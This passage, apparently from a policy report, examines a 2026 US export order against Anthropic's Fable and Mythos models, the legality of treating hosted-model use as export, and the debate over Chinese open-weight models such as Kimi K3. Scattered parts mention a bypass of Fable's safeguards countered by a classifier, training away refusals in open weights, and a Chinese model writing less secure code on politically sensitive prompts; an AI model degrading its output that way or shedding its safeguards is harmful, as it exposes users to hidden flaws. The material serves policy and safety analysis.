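On 30 June Lutnick announced that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Access to Fable returned the next day.

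By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks both requests and answers. The company says the classifier blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, although it also blocks a larger number of harmless coding requests. Anthropic promised the government computing power for joint research and earlier access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security.

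Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that he set no criteria for doing so and offered no hearing or appeal. (Spencer Fane is the law firm that represented a customer suing over the order.)

Other companies noticed the order. On the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved customers because the government had asked it to. Developers may be free on paper to decline the review process in the executive order. But in July, according to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, reminded a House committee that BIS could restrict a model if its developer bypassed the review, and said that companies were now aware of this.

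### The powers Lutnick cited

To require a licence, Commerce needed the power to act without first making a public rule, an item subject to the EAR, and a transaction that counts as exporting that item. Lawyers have raised doubts about all three.

According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick cited two powers. One, in section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. In a letter, the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four House members from both parties asked him whether Commerce had first gone through that section's interagency and public notice process. They also asked whether any unrestricted open-weight models had the ability that worried the department.

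Kessler later testified that the order had not gone through an interagency review and didn't need one, because BIS doesn't necessarily follow the licensing process when it sends an is-informed letter. That is how such letters normally work, but it doesn't obviously answer the question about section 4817, which has its own procedure.

The other power, section 744.22(b) of the EAR, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS some factual basis for seeing that risk, but knows of no precedent for using those grounds against every foreign person. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says that BIS's earlier letters to chip exporters concerned particular buyers.

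Commerce could reply that the section covers diversion as well as direct sales, and that a user in Canada might pass Fable's answers to a Chinese agency. But an American could do the same, and the letter did not restrict American users.

It is also unclear what the order controlled. Lutnick's letter named the models, not their weights or source code. The EAR define technology as information required to develop, produce or use some other item, and Mayer Brown notes that the letter didn't identify one. Commerce could instead have called the models software, which the EAR also cover. But the deemed-export rule exempts object code, so Anthropic's foreign employees in California might then have been free to keep using the models.

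### Is a reply to a prompt an export?

The most doubtful step was treating the use of a hosted model as an export. Lutnick's letter covered sending the models out of the United States, moving them between or within foreign countries, and releasing them to a foreign person, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*. Emailing the weights to someone in Berlin would clearly be an export. But a Canadian who asks Fable to summarise a contract receives only the summary. The weights stay on the server, and she doesn't see them, the architecture or the code.

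In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that potential access to technology isn't a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. The Harvard Law Review essay concludes that it would be "a considerable stretch" to treat a prompt and its reply as a release of the model.

Commerce's best answer is probably that a rival could use Fable's replies for distillation. Anthropic has complained that DeepSeek and other Chinese laboratories copied its models' abilities this way. The essay compares this to object code, which BIS exempts from the deemed-export rule even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. If sharing object code doesn't count as releasing the source code despite that possibility, it is hard to see why a reply should count as a release of the model because distillation is possible.

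The comparison isn't perfect, since distillation may be the more practical way to copy a valuable product. But distillation requires a huge number of replies from the model, and it produces a new set of weights that imitates the original. The risk of distillation would justify limits on bulk querying or on customers who appear to be rival laboratories, but it is a poor reason to block individual foreign users, such as a Canadian lawyer asking about one contract.

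BIS's earlier opinions on cloud computing also count against the order. In 2011 it decided that a cloud provider isn't the exporter of technology its users download, and so doesn't need deemed-export licences for foreign IT staff who can see that data, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. A 2014 opinion dealt with software that customers use over the internet. Mayer Brown reads these two and one from 2009 as consistently holding that remote use isn't an export unless technology or source code is transferred. All three were still on BIS's website when Lutnick sent his letter.

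Congress had considered the same gap. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate foreigners' remote access to items under the EAR. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown take the bill as a sign that BIS lacked this power. The bill is only modest evidence of that, since legislators sometimes pass a law to confirm a power an agency may already have. But together with the three opinions, it would have made the government's position harder to defend in court.

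Rozenshtein describes another theory, which avoids the question of whether the user receives the model. If Fable tells a foreign user how to build a hacking tool that is on the control list, the answer might be information necessary to develop a controlled item, which would make it "technology." Anthropic would plainly have released the answer, because the user can read it.

This theory could support a control on certain answers, but it doesn't fit the June order well. Lutnick restricted two whole models, including output such as translations and recipes, and named no controlled item that their answers would help someone build. Rozenshtein thinks Commerce would have to defend the ban as a precaution, arguing that Anthropic's filters couldn't be trusted to stop the dangerous answers. That defense would depend on the dispute about the bypass.

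Treasury's sanctions cover some cloud services, but the Berman Amendment exempts "informational materials" from the law behind them, and Lutnick didn't rely on that law.

### Legion's lawsuit

Anthropic never challenged the order in court. thezvi thought the company could plausibly win, but that suing would hurt its chances of a settlement.

Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes software for drafting and managing legal cases, sued over the order on 23 June. It had been building Fable into its products and employed developers in Canada. The suit, *Legion LegalTech Corp. v. United States*, asked the federal trial court in Washington to set the order aside. TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reports Legion's argument that no export classification covers access to a cloud-hosted model. Legion also argued that the order exceeded the government's statutory powers and that Fable's output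 counted as informational material.

Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, and Legion dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The encryption cases ended similarly, when the government changed its rules before a final ruling. So no court has yet decided whether using a hosted model is an export.

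Legion might have struggled to get one even if it had persisted. Congress has barred courts from reviewing many export-control decisions, which is why the Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction on the transfer of gun files. A judge might still have considered whether Commerce had exceeded its statutory authority or violated the Constitution, but the government would probably have first disputed the judge's power to do so.

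### If Anthropic had published the weights

If Anthropic had planned to put Fable's weights on a public website and Lutnick's letter had arrived the day before, there would be no dispute about prompts and replies. Rozenshtein calls weights "the cleanest fit" for export controls because they are the technology itself. The EAR would cover the weights because they would still be unpublished. Anthropic couldn't argue that nothing had left the country, but it could still object that the risk to military intelligence didn't justify a worldwide rule, or that the First Amendment protected publication.

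If the letter had arrived three days after publication, as it did after Fable's launch, it would probably have had no legal effect on the public copies. Section 744.22 covers only items subject to the EAR, which excludes published material. The Harvard Law Review essay suggests that even the hosted Fable might have qualified for this exclusion, but that is doubtful because none of Anthropic's many users could download the model or pass on a copy.

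So export law is strongest against open weights just before release and may no longer apply just after. In June the government acted after the launch, when Amazon reported a problem. With an open model, that would have been too late in practice as well as in law. To stop an open release, officials would have to decide beforehand, from their own tests, and the prior-restraint objection is strongest when the government forbids publishing something that nobody has yet misused.

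R Street argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, and that a hosted model has none. This is right about restrictions based on nationality, which Anthropic couldn't check. But the shutdown showed that the company itself was a very effective chokepoint, and a published model has no such chokepoint.

How the dispute ended also depended on Anthropic's control of the models. The company added a classifier on its own servers, which applied the new safeguard to every Fable user. The developer of an open model could publish a safer version, but people who already had the old one could keep it. Fable and Mythos run on the same underlying model, and much of what made Fable safer was software around it. If Fable's weights had been public, anyone who downloaded them and trained away the refusals might have ended up with something close to Mythos.

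### Anthropic's objections and the argument for open weights

Much of the AI industry signed an open letter in July defending open-weight models, but Anthropic did not. The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights* noted that the company had itself used one of the letter's arguments six weeks earlier. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complained that other public models could already do what had alarmed officials. If so, a restriction takes the ability away only from people who obey it. Supporters of open weights make the same argument against banning a model when people can download others just as capable.

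The Next Web also says Anthropic could distinguish between selling access to a model it controlled, as it wanted to continue doing in June, and giving everyone a permanent copy. Its claim that Fable was no riskier than existing models relied on its safeguards and on monitoring that would let it shut down attacks. It had also begun keeping customers' data for 30 days to study jailbreaks. Once people download an open-weight model, its developer can no longer enforce safeguards, monitor use or collect this data.

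That position is consistent, but it doesn't answer the argument about existing models. If people can already download a model that does the same harm, publishing another adds little risk, whether or not its developer can monitor users. The ability to monitor users matters for a model that would give attackers something new. Anthropic puts Mythos in that group by saying it is better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws.

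Anthropic also objected to how the government had acted. It supports letting the government block unsafe releases if Congress sets out a fair and transparent process based on technical facts, and it later drafted its own bill. A developer of open-weight models could make the same complaint about a secret letter and still reject the power that Anthropic wants Congress to create.

The shutdown gave customers a practical reason to prefer open models. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, told The Verge that companies were signing backup contracts with foreign suppliers and installing open-weight models because they now had to plan for political risk. Any hospital that had built its software on Fable lost access to the model overnight, but a model downloaded to its own machines would have kept working.

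## Kimi K3 and the dispute over banning Chinese open-weight models

In July 2026, two weeks after Anthropic restored access to Fable 5, the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which was nearly as capable, and promised to publish its weights on 27 July. American officials threatened sanctions. Reports of a possible ban on Chinese models then started a public argument among AI companies over whether to restrict open weights at all. By early December, the US government had tightened the rules on chips, but it had apparently neither sanctioned Moonshot nor banned Americans from using Chinese open models.

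K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses about 104 billion of them for each token, according to Latent Space (2026). In Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert called it the strongest open model yet and thought it had cut the gap with the best closed models to perhaps three to five months. thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, guessed the gap was six months. Scientific American reported that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after the launch because it ran out of computing capacity. K3 was cheap, and American companies were already switching to Chinese models to save money.

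### Banning publication and banning use

On 20 July, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that K3 had revived several plans that officials had considered in 2025:

- The Commerce Department would put Chinese AI laboratories on its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that exporters may not supply without a licence.
- The National Security Agency and the White House cyber office would issue a warning about Chinese laboratories, to discourage American companies from using their models.
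- An executive order would let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches.
- Commerce would restrict Chinese open models under its powers over technology supply chains.

Officials who feared stifling innovation had stopped all four, but some of those officials had since left. To avoid friction with Beijing, the administration also held off in June 2026 on adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, although an interagency panel had approved the additions, according to Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*.

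These plans were aimed at American businesses that use Chinese models. None would have stopped American developers from publishing weights, and stopping them would not have affected K3. But a ban on using Chinese models could also restrict publication if it extended to Hugging Face, the American website where many developers, including Chinese ones, post their weights. If the government ordered Hugging Face to remove Chinese models, it would be stopping an American publisher from distributing foreign files.

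K3's size makes a ban on use easier to enforce against businesses. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, the weights fill about 1.4 terabytes, so nearly everyone who runs the model needs a data centre. Officials could find the large American data centres, but a criminal could rent machines in another country.

The harshest proposal, a 2025 bill from Senator Josh Hawley, would have banned imports of any AI technology developed in China, starting 180 days after it became law. In 2026, Axios' sources expected slower measures, such as government purchasing rules and public pressure on companies that use Chinese models.

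### Distillation as a reason for sanctions

On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the President's chief science adviser, accused Moonshot of building K3 by distilling Fable on an industrial scale. He also alleged that Moonshot had used a platform designed to evade detection and had trained on export-controlled Nvidia servers in Thailand (Stout 2026, *Open Models, Closed Minds*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and Entity List designations would be options when Chinese companies' distillation "cross[es] the line into IP theft".

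Kratsios objected to covert, large-scale copying through distillation, which typically involves fake accounts or breaches of the developer's terms. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) quotes him as calling the legitimate use of distillation vital to open innovation.

In April the House Foreign Affairs Committee had already voted 43–0 for the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, according to IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, says it would create a public list of foreign organisations that extract abilities from closed American models and authorise sanctions against them. In August a bipartisan group of senators introduced a similar bill, the Blocking Large-Scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act (Office of Senator Bill Hagerty, 2026). Both bills target companies that copy models and would not ban open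 weights generally.

There is good evidence that Moonshot copied something. Stout cites Anthropic's disclosure that Moonshot and two other Chinese laboratories collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, so any one of them could look like a busy customer's. Bessent also said officials had found watermarks from American models in Chinese ones.

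It is much less clear that copying Fable explains K3's quality. Because of the June shutdown, Moonshot had less than three weeks of access to Fable before it announced K3. Moonshot could still have copied Fable in that time, because developers can use distillation late in training. But Lambert thought distillation had contributed little to K3's quality, and so did Dean Ball, who works for OpenAI and had no obvious reason to flatter a Chinese competitor. thezvi called the model "somewhat distilled".

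People also disagree about whether distillation is theft. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, calls that description nonsense. He compares distillation to learning from someone else's answers and notes that the leading laboratories trained their own models on other people's work. This is a fair reply to the word "theft", but it doesn't excuse opening thousands of accounts under false names. The House bill, however, covers more than fraud. The Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) supports the bill's aim but objects that its definition of extraction relies heavily on violations of terms of service. Since developers write those terms, they could largely decide which uses of their products might lead to sanctions.

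The accusation against Moonshot is about how it trained K3, and it would be just as serious if the company had kept the weights secret. Sanctions might deter other companies from copying American models, but they couldn't remove K3 from anyone's computer.

### What an Entity List designation would do

Axios reported that putting a Chinese laboratory on the Entity List would "effectively cut off U.S. access" to its models. Stout disagrees, because the list restricts exports *to* the listed company and doesn't stop Americans from downloading what the company publishes.

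The case of the Chinese developer Zhipu, also called Z.ai, supports Stout. Zhipu is already on the list, but Uren (2026) recounts in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that Hugging Face ran Zhipu's GLM 5.2 on its own hardware in July 2026 to investigate a break-in. A designation can still frighten companies away from a model and cut a laboratory off from American chips and software, but it doesn't work as a ban on use.

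### Sanctions and the Berman Amendment

Sanctions reach further because the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) allows the President to declare a national emergency and then block Americans' dealings with a foreign company, including payments and contracts.

Sanctions on Moonshot could make K3 hard for large American companies to offer. According to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, K3's licence requires any company that sells access to models and has annual revenue above $20 million to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. An American cloud provider generally couldn't sign that agreement if Moonshot were sanctioned. A small startup wouldn't need the agreement, but it could still be affected if sanctions covered the model file itself.

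The President's powers under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) may not extend to banning Chinese open-weight models. The Berman Amendment, a 1988 change to the sanctions laws, prevents the President from using those powers to regulate, "directly or indirectly", the import or export of "any information or informational materials". The amendment's text, as quoted in *Marland v. Trump*, lists examples such as publications, films, photographs and CD-ROMs. In 1994 Congress added newer media to the list and the words "regardless of format or medium of transmission", according to the opinion in *TikTok v. Trump*.

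Courts enforced the exemption in 2020, when the Commerce Department tried to stop American companies from providing the services that TikTok needed to run. In *Marland*, the government argued that it was regulating only transactions between businesses. ASIL's *An "IEEPA-Free Zone" for TikTok and other Chinese Mobile Applications?* explains that Judge Wendy Beetlestone focused instead on the effect on users and blocked the restrictions. The users were exchanging videos, which are much like the films on Congress's list.

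No court appears to have decided whether a weights file is informational material. A broad reading has some support because the exemption's list of examples isn't exhaustive, and the lawmakers who negotiated the 1994 text wanted to protect the flow of information "without regard to the type of information, its format, or means of transmission", as quoted in *Marland v. Trump*. But they also described the exemption as covering information that the First Amendment protects. A Justice Department rule on foreign access to Americans' data defines the same phrase more narrowly, as "limited to expressive material" (eCFR, *Information or informational materials*). If a court agreed, it would have to decide whether model weights are expressive, which is also the main dispute under the First Amendment.

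The TikTok cases are only a partial precedent for K3, because TikTok carried videos across borders. When an American company runs K3 in Ohio, the model generates its answers there, and only the weights have come from China. For the exemption to apply, a judge would have to find that the weights themselves are informational. Moonshot's own online service is closer to TikTok, because its answers are text that arrives from abroad. So the exemption might protect the online service more clearly than the downloaded weights, even though only the service receives Americans' data.

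The exemption does not cover some exports that other laws control. That exception wouldn't help officials much here, because they would be trying to block the import of a foreign file.

### The supply-chain rules and Congress

Commerce can also restrict foreign technology through its rules on information and communications technology and services (ICTS). *Test, Standardize, Restrict* proposes using these rules to stop American firms from hosting Chinese models or sending data to Chinese services, and gives two precedents. In June 2024 Commerce prohibited products from Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, because Russian law could force the company to help Russia's intelligence services. In January 2025 the department restricted companies under Chinese or Russian jurisdiction from supplying a whole category of technology for internet-connected cars.

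The Kaspersky comparison is weak for downloaded weights. Antivirus software has privileged access to a computer and receives regular updates from its maker. A weights file on an American server does not communicate with anyone unless someone connects it to other software. The model itself could still be flawed. The security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek's R1 model wrote code with severe security flaws up to 50% more often when a prompt mentioned subjects that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. Just Security's essay therefore recommends testing Chinese models and publishing the results, which even opponents of a ban could accept, before restricting any of them.

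The Berman Amendment probably limits the ICTS rules as it does sanctions, because the rules grew out of a 2019 executive order that relied on IEEPA. Stout thinks restrictions on services and transactions have the best chance in court. A rule against American cloud companies selling access to K3 would fit that description better than a rule against possessing the model file. However, *Marland* shows that a judge may also consider how a rule on business transactions affects people outside those transactions.

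Congress could avoid the exemption by passing a new law, as it did in 2024 when it required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market. The D.C. Circuit (2024) upheld that law under strict scrutiny, and the Supreme Court upheld it under intermediate scrutiny. But lawmakers were worried about a company that kept running the service and collecting data. Moonshot doesn't control a copy of K3 on an American server, so it has nothing comparable to sell. A ban on use would also raise the question of Americans' right to receive foreign speech.

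The government has the most freedom when it acts as a customer, since it can refuse to buy products that use Chinese models without forcing anyone else to stop using them.

### What had happened by December

The voluntary testing framework that the White House finished in August left out open models and stated that nothing in it restricted them after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). The policy on Chinese models remained unsettled. The framework relies on companies wanting the American government's goodwill, so it was never likely to cover Moonshot.

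The firmest action came in November, when the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule meant to stop Chinese companies from getting around the chip controls by renting advanced chips in other countries (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster, exporters now need a licence if a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Thailand, where Moonshot had allegedly used Nvidia servers, and to four other countries.

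This may make it harder to train a successor to K3, whether or not its developer plans to publish it. Americans can download K3 as before.

### The industry letter

On 24 July, four days after the first report of a revived ban, 25 companies and organisations published an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The first signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Dell, Palantir, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Mistral, Mozilla, the Linux Foundation, and the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator. Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend. By 3 August more than 270 organisations had signed, including Amazon and SpaceX but not Anthropic, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026).

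The signatories' first argument is about access and competition. Startups, universities and hospitals can build on an open model without training their own, and can save expensive frontier models for the tasks that need them. Two days earlier, Y Combinator and 178 other founders and companies had made the same argument about Chinese models. Nearly half of the founders who responded to their survey used open-weight models in their products, according to JP Schnapper-Casteras, writing for the Atlantic Council. A ban on use would take those models from American startups while their foreign competitors kept them.

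The second argument is that customers with their own copy of a model don't depend on one supplier. This argument needed little defence in July 2026, because Fable's customers had lost access overnight a few weeks earlier.

On security, the signatories concede that nobody can recall published weights and that modified copies are hard to trace. But they argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' models, and that relying on a few closed models creates a few points of failure. The only evidence the letter offers for these claims is a comparison with open-source software.

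They also want American technology to spread, and warn that premature restrictions could drive innovation overseas. China's government wants its own models to spread too. On 17 July, President Xi Jinping urged other countries to seize the "historic opportunity" of open-source AI, the Atlantic Council reports. The worry, as Masnick puts it, is that if a generation of developers builds on Kimi or Qwen, a Chinese model could become basic infrastructure, as Linux did.

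That is a strong reason not to restrict American releases. It can be used both for and against a ban on using Chinese models, because every American startup that builds on K3 also helps K3 become the standard. Just Security's essay objects that Chinese models are displacing American open developers in their own market. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* counters that bans weaken the incentive to innovate and invite retaliation. It gives the example of punitive tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which have raised American prices. The letter doesn't address this difficulty, since it never mentions China.

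### Amodei's alternative to a ban

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered in an Anthropic post on 27 July that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called such models a public good if they have no dangerous capabilities.

His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military dominance or repression. This danger doesn't depend on whether the model is open, and the most dangerous model might be trained in secret and given only to the Chinese military. He also fears that people will use models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. He thinks open models from any country may be riskier in this respect, but says that banning American businesses from using them wouldn't help because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses."

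This is a good objection to a ban on use. The strongest answer is that a Chinese model could also endanger the businesses that use it, by writing insecure code for them. Amodei's post doesn't address that risk.

He asks for three other measures. He wants the United States to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, including by stopping smuggling, and to act against industrial-scale distillation. He also wants mandatory safety testing before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He concedes that testing would have to be global to be effective, so China would have to take part.

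Amodei agrees with the signatories about access, competition and customer control. He disputes two claims he attributes to them: that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He expects biology to favour the attacker, because a model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly while a defence takes years to produce and distribute. On safety, the signatories are more careful than he suggests, writing that openness "may be" one of the most important paths. But they state flatly that open models broaden defensive capability, and he is right that this needs testing.

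Masnick was not persuaded by Amodei's denial, and the full title of his article says that Anthropic "just wants to ban everything that makes them good". This is unfair as a criticism of the chip controls, which would hamper closed Chinese models as much as open ones. It is a stronger criticism of mandatory testing. Amodei writes that the tests should show whether an open model's risks can be reduced, but he doesn't say what happens if they can't. If the government may then block the release, as Anthropic has proposed elsewhere, an open developer would be at the same disadvantage as under SB 1047. Amodei can consistently oppose a ban on open models as a category and support rules under which the most capable ones might never be released.

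### Ball on investment, and the replies

Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser who is now head of strategic futures at OpenAI, posted his thoughts on K3 the day after its launch; onusoz (2026) reproduces them in full. He called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist", meaning they slow AI progress, because they discourage investment in the expensive computing needed for better models. He expected that if open models came to dominate, companies would stop paying for frontier development and the state would have to provide AI as a public service, an outcome he called "full AI communism".

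Ball did not ask for a ban. He thought K3 made the world only slightly more dangerous, and said he might be comfortable with open models at that level of risk. He predicted that the administration would instead create "regulatory risk", for instance by issuing bulletins about possible backdoors, until banks and other regulated companies avoided Chinese models. The warnings, he said, "needn't be that well justified". He presented this as a guess about what officials would do, but also called it their best strategy.

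Lambert accepts that cheap open models reduce closed laboratories' profits and that investors will then give those laboratories less money for the next model. He considers this good for society because AI spreads more widely, power is less concentrated in a few companies, and everyone gets more time to deal with new dangers. He disagrees with Ball about whether slower progress at the frontier is bad.

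Stout disputes the economics, pointing out that Linux is free and copies many functions of Windows and macOS, yet companies built Android and much of the cloud business on it. He also argues that if customers still pay for the best models, free ones are little threat, and if they don't, the best models weren't worth the price. Ball's answer is that customers might gladly pay for a frontier model for the few months before an open model catches up, but that may be too short a time to earn back the cost of training it. That depends on revenue and training costs, for which neither Stout nor Ball gives figures.

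The word "communism" attracted the most attention, though it was the least helpful part of the debate. Schnapper-Casteras recalls that Microsoft's chief executive said something similar about Linux in 2000. Microsoft is now one of the letter's first signatories.

### The case for dissidents

Alex Gladstein of the Human Rights Foundation bases his case for open-weight models on the needs of activists rather than American industry. *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (Gladstein, 2026) describes an activist planning a protest overnight with the help of AI. If she uses ChatGPT or Claude, her questions go to a company, and a government may demand them or a spy may steal them. She may also be unable to pay, since closed services generally require a card from a trusted bank. With an open model on her own laptop, she has neither problem.

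An American ban on using the models could hurt an activist in Iran even though it wouldn't bind her. People like her find the models on Hugging Face, which might take them down because of the ban.

Gladstein admits that models small enough for a phone aren't yet powerful enough to run the personal assistants that activists need. K3 is powerful enough but too large for an activist to run herself, so she would have to use it through someone else's data centre and trust the owner. His argument is therefore strongest for small and medium-sized models, which a rule limited to frontier models might not cover. Activists may also not want to use a Chinese model for every purpose. Just Security's essay notes that a locally hosted Chinese model still repeats the Chinese Communist Party's positions, such as denying the Tiananmen Square massacre, though users can try to remove this with further training.

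He is less reliable when he accuses the top American AI companies of opposing open weights. By then, Google and OpenAI had signed the letter, and Anthropic had rejected a ban.

### Who gains from each position

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and outside adviser to the White House on AI, accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting "the government to eliminate their open-source competition". A source told Axios that those laboratories or their allies approached the administration every three to five months with an idea for banning open models. The source didn't name the laboratories or allies involved. Greg Brockman of OpenAI said he hadn't been involved in any such conversation about Chinese models.

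Anthropic has a commercial interest in restricting cheap open models, which threaten its income. It sells access to closed models at premium prices, publishes no weights, and in July was preparing for its November stock market listing. Action against distillation would also protect its product. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* adds that the company is poorly placed to criticize copying because it paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. However, Amodei rejected a ban, even though he acknowledged that it would shield American AI companies from competition.

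Nvidia has just as clear a motive, because it sells chips and open models need chips to run. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026) points out that open models often run in company data centres and regional clouds, whose owners, unlike Google and Amazon, have no chips of their own design to use instead of Nvidia's. Nvidia also publishes its own open models and, according to Gladstein, has bought Hugging Face. The chip controls that Amodei wants would reduce Nvidia's sales.

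The same test applies to the other signatories. Dell sells servers. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator invest in startups that want to avoid paying frontier-model prices. Tom's Hardware says none of the first 25 signatories sells access to a closed frontier model, but Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its cloud and owns a large stake in the company. Signing may conflict less with Google's and OpenAI's interests than it first appears, because they also publish some smaller open models and the letter commits them to nothing. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* notes that they had at first abstained, and Masnick thinks they signed because coverage had come to focus on their absence. Even Moonshot's openness is partly commercial, since its licence requires large hosting companies to negotiate terms with it.

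Nearly every company took a position that suits its business, so dismissing the arguments of everyone who stands to gain would leave hardly any. It also wouldn't settle the factual questions. Amodei's point that criminals won't obey a rule for American businesses is just as true if Anthropic profits from closed models, and startups would lose K3 under a ban regardless of Nvidia's interest in selling them chips to run it.

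A company's self-interest matters more when it asks others to take its word for something. Outsiders mostly can't see Anthropic's account records, so its claims about who copied Claude deserve an independent check before the government sanctions anyone. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says fears of backdoors in Chinese models are a misconception, and that claim deserves a check too. Government testers can examine both. CAISI and its British counterpart showed in July that they could do this kind of work quickly, when they published a joint assessment of K3's hacking abilities a week after its launch. They found K3 well behind other frontier models.

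## Kimi K3.1 Pro and the evidence on what a restriction would prevent

Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a stronger model than Kimi K3, on 23 October 2026, while the US government was still undecided about Kimi K3. It published the weights on 4 November. Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from the model's later training and reported how much difference this made. Developers rarely publish such figures, which help governments judge whether filtering could replace a ban. The release also reduced what an American ban could achieve, because anyone can now download a model close to the best closed ones.

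### What Moonshot removed

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with much more post-training, the training that follows a model's initial learning from a huge amount of text. In this stage, Moonshot mostly let the model attempt tasks and reinforced what worked. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, K3.1 Pro scored 65.7%, compared with 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra.

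Hacking ability rose along with coding ability. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot traced the rise in hacking ability to security-related text in the data for an intermediate training stage and to security tasks among the later exercises. The company removed both for the open release and kept the general coding tasks. For comparison, it also tested a version trained with the security material left in.

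The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software, including Node.js and the Linux kernel, with the usual protections switched on. Each model got the program's source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had to make the program run code the model chose. The unfiltered version succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the filtered version on 81%. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that K3 scored 33%.

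Filtering doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but removed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. An attacker who switches from K3 to K3.1 Pro still gets a model that is far better at writing exploits. This is probably because writing an exploit is mostly programming. A model that can follow the Linux kernel's code well enough to repair it already has much of the skill needed to exploit it.

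Moonshot itself designed and ran the test that produced these figures. The tasks start from a known flaw and a hint, so they measure how well a model exploits flaws, not how well it finds new ones. This was also a weak trial of filtering as a method because the filtering came late. K3.1 Pro started from K3's weights, which already contained whatever K3 had learned about security.

### Filtering from the start

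O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran a stronger trial in *Deep Ignorance* by filtering the data before training. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. The models trained on filtered data knew much less about the subject and did as well as the others on unrelated tests.

The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of threat-related text, while safeguards added after the main training had usually failed within a few dozen steps. This matters for open weights because users can retrain the model, and teaching it something it never learned takes more training than removing a refusal.

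Filtering did not stop the models from using dangerous information supplied to them, for instance through a search tool. The models were also far smaller than K3.1 Pro, and a much larger model might work out some of the missing knowledge from ordinary science. An Anthropic experiment had a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data, which cut the model's advantage over random guessing on questions about such weapons by a third.

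An article in CTC Sentinel (2026), a counterterrorism journal published at West Point, distinguishes the knowledge a model contains from whether it will provide that knowledge to a would-be terrorist. Refusals affect only whether the model provides it. Filtering targets the knowledge itself, but the article warns that a model able to reason like a doctoral chemist will understand explosives. Filtering therefore looks most promising for narrow, specialised facts, such as how to work with a particular pathogen, and much less promising for hacking, where the dangerous skill is close to the one that customers want.

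### Worst-case tests

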